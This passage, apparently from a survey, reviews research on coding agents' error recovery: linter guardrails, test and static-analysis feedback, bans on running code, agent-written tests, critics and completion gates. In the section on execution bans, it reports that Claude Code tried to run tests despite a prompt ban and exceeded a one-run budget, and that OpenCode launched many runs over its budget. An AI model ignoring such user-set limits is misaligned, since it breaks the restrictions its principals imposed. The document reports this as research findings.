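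*Recovery-Bench* provides more direct evidence that models differ in how well they recover. It starts agents from the environments and histories of failed runs, and the models' relative performance was markedly different from that on fresh tasks. GPT-5 did comparatively poorly on terminal tasks from a clean start but much better when it took over a failed run. In Luo and colleagues' study, by contrast, models that wrote better first solutions generally also repaired more of their detected errors. Those agents were fixing their own recent work, which may require the same skills as writing it, whereas an agent that takes over a failed run must first work out what another agent did wrong.

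## Tool guardrails in software-engineering agents

An agent can't always undo a mistake, so some scaffolds check actions before they take effect. A guardrail is a rule built into a tool that immediately rejects or flags a bad action. For example, a coding agent's editing tool can use a linter, which looks for errors in code without running it. If the linter finds a serious error in a proposed edit, the tool leaves the file unchanged and returns an error message to the agent.

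Suppose the agent working on the price library wants to remove commas only when three digits follow the last one. It asks the editing tool to replace line 42, which turns commas into decimal points, with three lines:

```
    if len(text.split(",")[-1]) == 3:
    text = text.replace(",", "")
    text = text.replace(",", ".")
```

Python requires extra indentation on the line after an "if", so the linter reports an error. The tool discards the edit and replies:

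```
Edit not applied. Line 43: expected an indented block after "if".
Line 42 is still: text = text.replace(",", ".")
```

The agent indents the line and tries again, and this time the tool applies the edit. Without the guardrail, the file would have stayed broken until the agent next ran the library. By then, the agent might have made more edits using line numbers that the bad edit had shifted.

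A linter would still have accepted the agent's original bad edit, because removing every comma was valid Python.

### SWE-agent's editor

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) introduced a scaffold with a guardrail on its editing command. The command replaces a range of lines and shows the agent the updated file. A linter blocks edits that introduce certain errors, such as broken syntax, wrong indentation or undefined names.

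The message rejecting an edit contains the error, the code as the edit would have left it, and the original code. Yang and colleagues tried leaving out each part during development. Without the error, the agent might misdiagnose its mistake. Without the edited code, it repeated the same edit more often, and without the original code, it sometimes based its next edit on code that was never in the file.

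The guardrail can also block correct work. To remove an argument from a function, an agent might delete it from the function's signature and then from the lines that use it. The first edit leaves those lines referring to an undefined name, so the linter rejects the edit. The agent has to work in the opposite order or make both changes in one edit.

Yang and colleagues tested variants of the scaffold with GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 relatively self-contained bug fixes:

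| Version | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| Editor without the linter | 15.0% |
| No special editor | 10.3% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| No special search tools | 15.7% |
| File viewer shows 30 lines instead of 100 | 14.3% |
| File viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Agent sees its full history instead of the last five results | 15.0% |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |
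| Separate baseline agent with only a shell | 11.0% |

Removing the linter from SWE-agent lowered its score by 3 percentage points, or nine tasks. This drop is larger than the variation across six runs of the full version, which scored between 17.3% and 18.7%. Removing the whole editor lowered the score by 7.7 points, to slightly below the shell-only baseline, which suggests that SWE-agent's search and viewing tools helped little without the editor.

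A badly designed tool could be worse than none. Agents whose search tool showed matches one at a time resolved fewer tasks than agents with no special search tools. They tended to go through every match, sometimes using up their budget.

On the full SWE-bench test set, 1,185 of 2,294 runs (51.7%) had at least one edit rejected by the linter, and those runs had a median of three rejections. Of the 286 successful runs, 113 (40%) had at least one. Attempts to edit eventually produced an edit the linter accepted 90.5% of the time, but after one rejection this fell to 57.2%. Some of that drop is probably because harder edits are more likely to fail in the first place, so it doesn't show that a rejection makes the next attempt worse.

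These figures measure recovery from rejected edits, not from bugs, since an accepted edit may still be wrong. Even with the linter, many runs failed because the agent made repeated bad edits and never recovered. GPT-4o sorted 248 failed runs by cause and attributed 23.4% to this problem and 52.0% to fixes that were incorrect or too narrow, which a linter generally can't detect.

### Feedback from static analysis and tests at Meta

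A scaffold can also report an error without rejecting the edit. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that uses Llama models to fix failing tests in Meta's code. After an edit, linters and other static analysis tools check the code. If they find errors, the scaffold keeps the edit, lists the errors and prompts the agent to review its changes.

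Maddila and colleagues tested this feedback on 123 real test failures. They also tested giving the agent the results of the failing tests after its edits:

| Feedback to the agent | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of five | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 28.5% | 46.3% | 6.8 |
| Static analysis | 34.1% | 49.0% | 8.4 |
| Test results | 43.9% | 61.0% | 12.2 |
| Both | 42.3% | 58.5% | 11.8 |

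On a single attempt, feedback from static analysis let the agent solve seven more failures, and feedback from test results let it solve 19 more. With both, it solved two fewer than with test results alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The two kinds of feedback probably overlap, since code with a syntax error usually fails its tests too.

The tests in this experiment also decided whether a fix counted as a success, so the agent could find out whether it had succeeded, unlike an agent on SWE-bench. The 15-point gain from test results may be larger than an agent would get from tests that cover only part of the task.

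Without either kind of feedback, the model solved 46.3% of the failed problems in at least one of five attempts, slightly more than it solved in a single attempt with test results. It could therefore solve many of these problems without the feedback, but not reliably, and someone would still need the tests to identify the successful attempt.

### Prevention, visibility and interface difficulties

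Removing a linter from an editing tool can change three things:

| Effect | In the price library | Recovery? |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | The broken code never enters the file, so later edits can't build on it | No |
| Visibility | The agent learns about the missing indentation immediately instead of at the next test run | Yes, if the agent then fixes it |
| Interface difficulty | The linter catches mistakes that the agent makes only because the tool wants line numbers and exact replacement text | No, if a better tool would avoid the mistake |

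Only visibility works through recovery, because recovery requires the agent to get back on course after an error. Discarding a bad edit limits the damage by returning the file to a working state, but it isn't recovery, because the original bug is still there. Telling the agent that the edit was discarded gives it a chance to repair its mistake. Without that message, the agent would carry on as if it had made the change.

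How hard an interface is to use can greatly affect a model's performance even when the model has no chance to recover from errors. Maddila and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 405B a file, detailed instructions for changing it and a single attempt without feedback. The model succeeded 30% of the time when it had to write a unified diff, the standard format for code changes, which uses line numbers and marks each added or deleted line, and 53% of the time when it wrote the old text and its replacement. Because the model had no feedback, the 23-point difference came entirely from the format.

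*Lita* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that this difficulty shrinks with stronger models but doesn't disappear. On a set of programming exercises, GPT-4o's edits succeeded 16.1% of the time in a diff format and 56.5% with text replacement, compared with 88.2% and 99.2% for Claude Opus 4. Text replacement can still cause errors because the model has to reproduce the old text exactly. *SWE-Edit* calls this format error-prone and has a separate model make the edits from the main agent's plan.

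In the SWE-agent ablation, the 3-point gain from the linter combines all three effects. Without the linter, the special editor still scored 4.7 points higher than no special editor. Much of that gain probably came from easier editing, although showing the updated file also helps an agent notice mistakes.

Researchers could separate the effect of preventing errors from the effect of showing them to the agent by comparing three versions of the same editor. The first would apply every edit without comment, the second would apply every edit and report any errors, and the third would reject faulty edits and report the errors. The gain from the first version to the second would measure the effect of showing errors. The further gain from the second to the third would mostly measure the effect of preventing them, though rejecting an edit also makes its error harder to ignore.

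### An agent with only a shell

In 2024, SWE-agent's *Agent Computer Interface (ACI)* documentation listed the linter among the features its developers had found "immensely helpful". A year later, the SWE-agent team released mini-SWE-agent, which has a core of about 100 lines of Python and a shell as its only tool, with no special editor or linter. The developers reported that it resolved 65% of SWE-bench Verified and wrote that, with more capable models, much of the earlier tooling was "not needed at all". They later reported 74% with Gemini 3 Pro. SWE-bench uses mini-SWE-agent for its "Bash Only" leaderboard, which compares models under the same scaffold.

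An agent with a shell can still run its code or a linter and see the errors. mini-SWE-agent's success therefore shows that a strong model can do well without a special editor, but not that it can do well without error signals.

Dai and colleagues compared scaffolds with and without special tools on SWE-bench Verified. OpenHands is a widely used scaffold with a richer set of tools. Lita, their own, has an editor, a search tool and tools for recording thoughts and plans, and they also tested a version with only a terminal:

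| Model | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | Lita | Lita, terminal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.6% | 39.6% | 35.6% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.0% | 52.8% | 53.0% | 48.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.0% | 64.8% | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.8% | 67.6% | 62.6% | 55.2% |

OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 9 points with GPT-4.1 but by only 0.2 with Claude Opus 4. Dai and colleagues propose as a general law that the gap between simple and complex scaffolds shrinks as models improve. Their own scaffold fits this law less neatly, since removing its special tools lowered its score by 16 points with GPT-4.1 and 4.2 with Claude Sonnet 4, but by 7.4 with Claude Opus 4.

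With Claude Opus 4, mini-SWE-agent, which also uses only a terminal, scored 12.4 points higher than the terminal-only version of Lita. Dai and colleagues say that mini-SWE-agent contains handcrafted rules that partly encode how to solve the tasks. An agent with a single tool can therefore still get considerable help from its scaffold.

### Guardrails with newer models

No published ablation appears to remove only the edit linter from a scaffold running a current frontier model. Some newer scaffolds still check edits. *openJiuwen* (2026) describes one that automatically shows the agent a limited list of code errors after relevant changes, much like Meta's static analysis, but doesn't isolate the effect on scores.

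The closest recent experiment comes from Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EviACT*. Their scaffold has three guardrails. One uses the output of a failing test to choose a few pieces of code that the agent may edit. Another, the compile gate, rejects a patch that has the wrong format, doesn't apply to the file or fails syntax or build checks. The last requires the target tests to pass before the full test suite runs. Meng and colleagues tested combinations of these on SWE-bench Lite with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaging three runs of each:

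| Guardrails | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 68.3% |
| Choice of code to edit | 70.3% |
| Compile gate | 75.5% |
| Target tests | 75.2% |
| All three | 81.0% |
| All three, as advice only | 72.7% |

The compile gate alone added 7.2 points, more than twice the effect of SWE-agent's linter with GPT-4 Turbo. The gate checks more than a linter does, and some of the errors it catches come from the patch format. The limit of 56 tool calls per run, 20 of them for patching, probably matters too. Without guardrails, an average of 8.8 patches per task failed validation, so catching bad patches early could save many of these calls. The gain might be smaller with a higher limit.

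The compile gate rejects fewer patches from stronger models, averaging 2.66 per task for GPT-4o and 0.8 for Claude Opus 5.5. Meng and colleagues examined 200 failed runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and none ended in a malformed patch or one that didn't compile. In 84% of them, the agent had missed the relevant code or made the wrong change to it. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) also reports that a better editing tool helped a stronger model less. Removing an editor that works with the structure of the code lowered Qwen3-32B's score on SWE-bench Verified by 3.2 points and GPT-5-mini's by 1.4.

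When Meng and colleagues gave the agent the results of all three checks but let it ignore them, its resolve rate was 4.4 points higher than with no guardrails. Enforcing the checks added another 8.3 points. This comparison comes close to separating the effect of showing errors from the effect of preventing them, but it covers all three guardrails together, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from rejecting faulty edits. Enforcement may also increase recovery, because an agent that can't proceed with a bad patch has to respond to the error.

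## What happens when coding agents may not run code

An agent without a linter can still find its mistakes by running the program. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task in 7,745 public records of SWE-bench runs. To measure how much running code helps, they also forbade three agents to do it. For the two with commercial models, Claude Code and Codex, the ban lowered the resolve rate by an average of only 1.25 percentage points.

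### Five levels of access

Lin and colleagues used the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Lite and the first 100 of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Code ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex ran GPT-5.2, and OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, ran a small model called Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Each agent attempted every task once at each of five levels of access:

- Under the ban, the prompt told the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and the project's dependencies were missing.
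- Two levels gave the agent a budget of one or three test runs.
- At the next level, the agent could run anything, but the prompt asked it to keep the cost in mind.
- With unlimited access, the prompt set no restriction.

| Agent and benchmark | Ban | Budget of one | Budget of three | Cost reminder | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63% | 61% | 62% | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64% | 64% | 65% | 67% | 67% |
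| Codex, Lite | 74% | 68% | 69% | 71% | 73% |
| Codex, Verified | 73% | 72% | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7% | 14% | 7% | 9% | 6% |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13% | 17% | 11% | 13% | 14% |

The agents could always read and search files, and even under the ban they had a plain Python interpreter. An agent fixing the price bug could have used the interpreter to see what a single text replacement does to "1,200", but not to run the library or its tests.

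When banned from running code, Claude Code used 56% fewer tokens on Lite and 62% fewer on Verified, and took about half as long. Codex, which ran tests about a third as often as Claude Code when it had unlimited access, used only 14% and 1% fewer tokens.

Claude Code didn't fully obey the ban. It tried to run tests about 0.8 times per task, and about half of those attempts showed whether a test had passed. With unlimited access, it got about five such results per task. To check whether the forbidden runs mattered, Lin and colleagues repeated the Verified tasks with the test commands blocked in Claude Code itself. It resolved 63% of them, compared with 67% with unlimited access. On the 84 Verified tasks where it had obeyed the original ban completely, it resolved 61.9% under the ban and 66.7% with unlimited access. Claude Code may therefore lose three to five percentage points on Verified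 when it can't run code, but these comparisons aren't independent because they all use the same unlimited runs.

### How large an effect the data allow

The ban affects the score only on tasks that an agent solves at one level of access and fails at the other. In the four comparisons with commercial models, the agents solved 16 tasks only under the ban and 21 only with unlimited access. The difference is 5 out of 400 pairs of runs, or 1.25 points. If the pairs are independent, the standard error is

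√(37 − 5²/400) / 400 ≈ 1.5 points,

which gives an approximate 95% interval from −1.7 to +4.2 points for the benefit of running code. The results are compatible with slight harm, no effect, or a benefit somewhat larger than the 3 points that SWE-agent gained from its linter.

The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the 400 pairs come from 200 tasks, each attempted by both agents. If running code helps on a particular bug, it may well help both agents.

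A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two conditions are equivalent. Lin and colleagues tested equivalence separately, by checking whether the 90% interval for the difference lay entirely within five points of zero. Only one of the six comparisons, Codex on Verified, met this standard. The four commercial comparisons together would also meet it, with an interval of about −1.3 to +3.8, but only if the pairs are independent.

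Even the top of the 95% interval is far below the 25 points that agents gained after their first complete attempt on Terminal-Bench. This may be partly because an agent that can't run its code takes more care with its first edit. The tasks also differ. Lin and colleagues note that execution may matter more for tasks such as speeding up a program, where the agent must measure how long each part takes.

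### Why the ban cost so little

According to Lin and colleagues, agents can usually find the faulty code by reading, and running code often doesn't correct the errors that remain.

Their main evidence for the claim about reading is that, on tasks they solved at both levels of access, the commercial agents edited a correct file in over 95% of cases even without running code. This is weak evidence by itself, because an agent can hardly fix a bug without editing the right file. On the tasks they failed both times, which are more informative, the agents still edited a correct file in 85% to 91% of cases, and the ban changed this rate by less than two percentage points. Editing the right file doesn't show that an agent located the fault, though, since it may have changed the wrong function.

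The commercial agents also made just one edit in 54% to 66% of tasks, whether or not they could run code. In those tasks, a test result could help the agent plan or confirm its patch, but it didn't lead the agent to revise it.

When the agents tested a wrong patch, the result was often misleading. For tasks that an agent failed both times, Lin and colleagues looked at the unlimited runs in which it had tested its patch. Claude Code had seen its own tests pass at least once in 65 of 80 such runs (81%), and Codex in all 52. This count is generous because it includes runs where the only test that passed was irrelevant. OpenAI found that some of the official tests are also flawed and reject patches that work correctly, which an agent can't discover by running its own tests.

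After the commercial agents' first edit, between 15% and 34% of their test runs ended in an environment error, such as a missing module, and so gave no evidence about whether the patch worked.

The results do not show that running code helps more on complicated bugs. On Verified bugs whose reference fix changed one block of code, Claude Code resolved 72.6% under the ban and 79.0% with unlimited access. Where the fix changed four or more blocks, it resolved six of 13 under the ban and three with unlimited access. Lin and colleagues suggest that test output can distract an agent from a problem it needs to consider as a whole, but with only 13 tasks, the reversal could easily be chance.

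### The small model and its budget of one

OpenCode did best when its prompt gave it a budget of one test run, resolving 14% of Lite tasks and 17% of Verified tasks, compared with 6% and 14% with unlimited access. Lin and colleagues suggest that a weak model with a small context window does better with one well-chosen run, because too much test output leaves little room for anything else.

But OpenCode didn't stay within the budget. It launched an average of 13 test runs per task on Lite and 11 on Verified, about as many as with unlimited access, so the improvement can't have come from running fewer tests. It submitted a patch more often, on 74 and 76 of the 100 tasks instead of 50 and 56. Something else in the prompt may have led it to finish. The prompt also included a warning that unused budget was a wasted opportunity, which could have changed how the model worked.

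Claude Code exceeded the same budget, making about six attempts per task. Only Codex came close to staying within it, averaging 1.2 attempts, and it resolved slightly fewer tasks than when it was banned from running code.

### Writing tests is not the same as running code

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents benefit from writing their own tests. It first examines published mini-SWE-agent runs of six models on all 500 Verified tasks. GPT-5.2 created a new test file on 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 created one on 83.6% of tasks and solved 74.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created one on 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

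GPT-5.2 may still have had execution feedback when it succeeded, because an agent that creates no test file can run the project's existing tests or a one-line script. Lin and colleagues counted an average of two test runs per task in 115 records of GPT-5.2 under the same scaffold.

Comparing models can't show what the tests contributed, because the models differ in many other ways. Comparing solved and unsolved tasks has a similar problem. The agents ran their new tests more often on tasks they failed (6.5 times) than on tasks they solved (4.8 times), presumably because hard bugs call for more testing. Chen, Peng and colleagues therefore changed the prompt for four models, asking two to write new tests and two not to:

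| Model | Request | Solved before | Solved after | Newly solved | No longer solved | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | 27 | 27 | +9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | 17 | 22 | −4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 | 304 | 43 | 56 | −49% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300 | 291 | 48 | 57 | −33% |

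GPT-5.2 went from almost never writing tests to writing them on nearly every task, and it solved the same number of tasks. None of the four differences is statistically significant. However, both models that stopped writing tests on most tasks solved fewer tasks. Together they solved 22 fewer out of 1,000, a drop of 2.2 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from a drop of 5.0 to a gain of 0.6. A small benefit from writing tests is quite possible, at least for these two weaker models. The new runs used different software versions from some of the published ones, which could account for part of the change.

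The contents of the test files help explain why they made so little difference. An assertion fails if a result differs from the expected value, whereas a print statement only displays the result and leaves the agent to spot an error. In tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 solved after writing tests, its test files contained an average of 20 statements that printed values and five assertions. The other models whose files the researchers analyzed also wrote more of these print statements than assertions.

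### Running the same test again

Agents sometimes repeat a test without having edited the code since they last ran it, so the result can't add any information about the patch. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, searched 1,200 agent runs on Verified for these repeats and found them in 50% to 83% of tasks, depending on the agent and model. The repeats accounted for up to 5.4% of the cost of a task.

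The researchers found three common reasons why agents repeated test runs. Some agents didn't know how to run a particular project's tests and kept hitting the same error. Others had lost part of the output, often because they had cut it short, and reran the test to see the rest. A third group was stuck and kept reconsidering the same diagnosis without acting on it. In one run, Claude Code executed the same Django test eight times and got the same module error each time.

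Hu and colleagues then added seven general rules to the agents' prompts, including instructions to learn how a project runs its tests, save the output and repeat a test only after a change or new evidence. On 200 other Verified tasks, the rules cut the cost of mini-SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 42% and repeated tests by 39%, while its success rate rose by half a percentage point. Most of the saving came from curbing other habits, such as rereading code and rewriting similar scripts. Still, the agent could skip many of its test runs without solving fewer tasks.

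### Giving agents better tests

If agents gain little from the tests they choose, better tests might help more. Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?*, tried this with tests that already existed. The projects in SWE-bench Verified have an average of almost 12,000 tests, far too many to run after every edit. Their system, TestPrune, works in three steps:

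1. A language model reads the issue and lists the functions that might be at fault.
2. The model picks about ten test files that seem relevant, and TestPrune records which lines of the suspect functions each test runs.
3. TestPrune repeatedly picks the tests that cover the most lines not yet covered, until no test adds any.

This leaves about nine tests, which take 52 seconds instead of 24 minutes. The agent gets a tool that runs them and an instruction to use it at the start and after writing a patch.

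With TestPrune, Trae Agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 351 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 325, and SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4 solved 186 of the 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks, up from 170. Both gains are just over five percentage points and statistically significant. The average cost per task fell by 8% for Trae Agent and 23% for SWE-agent. Both agents could already run any test, so the gains came from having relevant tests and a prompt to use them, not from being able to run code.

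The selected tests helped partly by giving the agent information. In one Django task, SWE-agent had originally changed the wrong function. With TestPrune, it found the right one from the name of a selected test and learned how to reproduce the bug from the test's code. In another task, a selected test served as an error signal, immediately revealing that the first patch had fixed one kind of database query but broken another.

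Good tests can also make an agent stop too soon. With TestPrune, Trae Agent failed 17 tasks that it had solved before, and SWE-agent failed eight, mainly because the selected tests covered the function but not the faulty behavior. The tests all passed, so the agent treated its patch as correct.

### The same agent with good and bad tests

In *EXECCRITIC*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) isolated test quality more directly by keeping the repair agent the same and changing who wrote its test. A separate test agent reads the issue and the faulty code but never sees the patch. The scaffold accepts its test only if the faulty code fails it. The repair agent then writes a patch, which the scaffold tests and submits immediately if it passes. If the patch fails, the repair agent sees the output and gets up to five rounds to revise the patch, but it can't read or change the test.

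In one Django task, the code was supposed to reject any argument of the wrong type. The first patch checked the type only if the argument was non-empty, so it accepted an empty list. The test exposed this error, and the repair agent corrected the condition.

To measure the quality of the tests, Tao and colleagues counted how often a test failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference fix. They then gave the tests to two versions of a Qwen3.5-35B repair agent, one of them trained to repair code using test feedback:

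| Source of the test | Tasks with a valid test | Resolved by the original agent | Resolved by the trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test supplied | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Original Qwen3.5-35B | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B trained to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The benchmark's own tests | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Both agents resolved more tasks with better tests, but with the worst tests both resolved fewer than with no tests. False alarms, in which a test rejects a correct patch, must account for most of that loss. If a bad test passes a wrong patch, the scaffold submits the same patch the agent would have submitted without the test. The score can fall below the baseline only if a test rejects a correct patch and the agent then breaks it. A bad test can therefore do the same kind of damage as a model that rereads its correct answer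 and changes it to a wrong one.

Writing a valid test is also a separate skill from fixing the bug. The original Qwen model fixed 61% of the bugs but wrote valid tests for only 22%. After it was trained on Python projects, its success rate at writing tests ranged from 67% for Rust to 2% for Java.

### What a near-perfect test would add

In the last row of the table, the oracle condition, the repair agent gets feedback from the benchmark's own tests for the bug. An agent can't have these tests in practice, but the results give a rough idea of how much performance could improve with better feedback. The original Qwen agent gained 8.2 points from the benchmark's tests, twice as much as it gained from GPT-5.6-sol's tests.

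Tao and colleagues also used GPT-5.6-sol as both test agent and repair agent:

| Benchmark | No test supplied | Its own tests | The benchmark's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 81.5% | 85.7% | 89.7% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 61.6% | 62.3% | 73.4% |

GPT-5.6-sol's own tests gave it about half the gain that the official tests did on Verified, but only 6% of that gain on Pro. Tao and colleagues suggest that the share is smaller on Pro because its issues require more behaviors at once. The test agent concentrates on a single behavior, but a typical Pro task has three official tests for the bug, compared with one for a typical Verified task.

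For this kind of bug fixing, test quality seems to limit agents much more than being unable to run code does. Banning execution lowered the commercial agents' scores by about one point, while the official tests raised GPT-5.6-sol's score by 8 to 12 points. This fits Meta's results, where an agent gained 15 points from seeing the results of the tests used to judge it.

However, the oracle gain probably overstates how much an ideal test could help. Official tests sometimes check for details that are missing from the issue, and their output can reveal those details to the agent. Some of the gain would then come from information about how the benchmark grades patches. Some may also come from extra computation, since the baseline agent got no further rounds of revision.

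Better tests also don't help when an agent can't make the repair. Even with the official tests, the original Qwen agent fixed only about a fifth of the tasks it had failed without them, and GPT-5.6-sol fixed 44% on Verified.

### Memorized fixes

Memorized fixes may make the ban on running code look less harmful on SWE-bench than it would be on new bugs. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tested models' memory by giving them a task's identifier and a few details from the issue, but no code. Every model showed clear signs of having seen more than 65% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, and recalled part of the actual patch or tests for more than 18%.

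If banning code execution makes no difference on tasks that a model has memorized, the average loss of 1.25 points understates the loss on the other tasks. If 18% of tasks are memorized, the loss on the rest is about 1.5 points. If 65% are memorized, it is about 3.6 points, and the top of the 95% interval is about 12 points, compared with 4.2 for all tasks. The 65% figure is too high for this purpose, because it includes cases where the model remembered only which file to change.

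Memorized file paths could still have helped agents locate bugs without running code. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench and up to 53% of the time for files outside it.

Memory may also hide a benefit of execution on difficult bugs. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed tasks that showed signs of contamination and recalculated the scores of the ten best entries on the Verified leaderboard. Their resolve rates fell by up to 11.8% in relative terms, and by more than 20% on tasks that would take a person one to four hours. If models rely on memory most for the hardest bugs, this could partly explain why Lin and colleagues found no larger benefit from execution on those bugs.

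Lin and colleagues checked for memorization by comparing the patches each agent wrote with and without the ban on running code. The two patches were identical in 24% of cases for Claude Code, 14% for OpenCode and 1% for Codex, so the agents were not usually reproducing a memorized patch. But an agent can remember the idea behind a fix and write it differently each time. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which compared agents' solutions with reference patches on its own tasks, acknowledges that low similarity doesn't rule out memorization.

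Lin and colleagues also point out that OpenCode's model finished training before the release of SWE-bench Verified, yet the ban made no difference to it on average. This offers little reassurance, because Verified is a selection of older GitHub issues whose fixes were already public. The model also solved so few tasks that the ban could not have lowered its score much.

### Older models

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 are about a year old, and banning code execution could affect newer models less or more. Stronger models leave fewer errors for a test to catch, but they also write better tests and use the results better. GPT-5.6-sol is newer than the models in the ban experiment and started from a higher score on Verified, yet it gained 4.2 points from tests it wrote separately from the patch.

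## Adding checks and reviewers to a scaffold

Besides using a separate test writer, a scaffold can tell an agent to test its work, stop it from finishing too early, or send the work to a critic, a separate model that looks for faults. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 of these designs across seven models. Critics helped most. They raised average accuracy by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and by 3.9 to 6.6 on SWE-bench Verified, and added at most 25% to the cost of a run.

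### What the agent sees

The designs act at four stages of a run:

- Initial instructions reach the agent before it starts. They tell it to run its finished work the way a user would, read the output and fix anything wrong.
- Reminders arrive during the run, either after each edit or every third turn after the first edit, up to four times. They tell the agent to run what it has changed before going on.
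- A completion gate acts when the agent tries to finish. Depending on the design, it asks the agent to reread its changes, asks it to run them, or tells it that an automated check has found the task incomplete. No such check has taken place, and the scaffold sends this message whether or not the work is right.
- A critic reviews the finished work. It receives the task and the agent's changes, and in two of the four designs also the agent's trajectory. It lists the requirements, runs its own tests without changing the work, and returns a list of faults. The agent can then revise its work, and the scaffold accepts the next submission without another review.

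If the price library had no tests, the agent would have to think of trying "3,50" itself, even if instructions, reminders or gates prompted it to run its code. A critic reads the task separately, so it might try that input and report that the result is wrong.

### Average gains and costs

Zhang and colleagues used 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench and about 30 from SWE-bench Verified, with three runs per task for each model and design. Without any added check, the models averaged 55.1% and 70.9%. The table gives the average gain in points for each kind of check, with the range across designs in brackets:

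| Added check | Designs | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Cost relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | 2 | 2.3 (1.2 to 3.3) | 1.4 (−1.1 to 3.9) | 0.93–1.08 |
| Reminders | 3 | 4.2 (3.5 to 5.4) | 2.1 (−0.3 to 3.6) | 0.85–1.12 |
| Gate that asks for a check | 5 | 3.3 (0.7 to 4.8) | 1.1 (−0.5 to 4.1) | 1.13–1.20 (one design) |
| Gate that rejects the work | 3 | 4.0 (2.1 to 6.0) | 5.2 (4.1 to 6.2) | 1.48–1.76 |
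| Critic | 4 | 7.7 (5.9 to 9.5) | 5.4 (3.9 to 6.6) | 1.00–1.25 |

The gate that only had agents reread their changes raised scores by 0.7 points on Terminal-Bench and 0.5 on SWE-bench Verified. This fits the earlier findings that models gain little from rereading their work without new evidence.

Reminders made agents check their work more often during a run. Without them, agents on Terminal-Bench followed only 6% to 14% of their editing turns with a recognizable check before editing again. Luo and colleagues found that agents almost always check a finished solution, so they seem to leave most of their checking until the end. When a reminder followed an edit, agents ran a check within two turns 58% to 72% of the time, depending on the model. Agents with reminders also wrote 14% to 25% less output on Terminal-Bench, perhaps because they caught some errors before building on them.

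These averages come from few tasks, and chance variation between runs gives each design's average gain a standard error of up to about 3 points, so we can't tell which of the four critic designs is best. Zhang and colleagues also chose tasks partly by how often models had solved them without added checks. If they reused those runs as the baseline, part of every gain could come from tasks that the models had failed by chance.

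### Rejecting work without checking it

The gate sends the same rejection to every agent that tries to finish, so the rejection gives the agent no information about its work. The work was probably right in more than half of the runs, and in those runs the rejection was a false alarm. Agents usually acted on it anyway. When the rejection came as a user message on Terminal-Bench, they then changed files in 86% to 96% of runs, depending on the model.

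Average accuracy still rose, whereas it fell 17 points when Laban and colleagues challenged models with "Are you sure?" Those models could only reconsider their answers, while an agent that can run its code can find out that an alarm was false.

On SWE-bench Verified, these baseless rejections gained about as much as the critics, though they cost far more because the agents worked for longer. On Terminal-Bench, the critics were 3.7 points ahead, more than twice the standard error of that difference. The averages conceal large differences between models:

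| Model | Terminal-Bench, rejection | Terminal-Bench, critic | SWE-bench, rejection | SWE-bench, critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | +7.5 | +14.9 | +0.8 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | +7.6 | +10.3 | +1.1 | +4.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | −1.2 | +4.5 | +11.5 | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +9.9 | +9.2 | +3.1 | +4.6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | +2.8 | +3.0 | +7.6 | 0.0 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | −1.2 | +4.2 | +0.4 | +17.0 |
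| MiniMax-M2.5 | +3.2 | +7.9 | +11.9 | +9.2 |

Kimi gained 17 points on SWE-bench Verified from critics and almost nothing from rejection, so it seems to have needed a critic to identify its errors. GLM-5.2 did better with rejection, where the scaffold returned the task without a critique. Without Kimi, the average gain from critics on the benchmark would be 3.5 points, less than the 6.0 from rejection.

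Five of the 56 combinations of model, critic design and benchmark scored below the baseline, by at most 3.4 points. Gates that prompted for a check sometimes did more damage, and one lowered DeepSeek V4-Flash's score on Terminal-Bench by 10.7 points. For most models, the result of a single run changes the score by about 1.2 points, so small gains and losses in individual combinations mean little.

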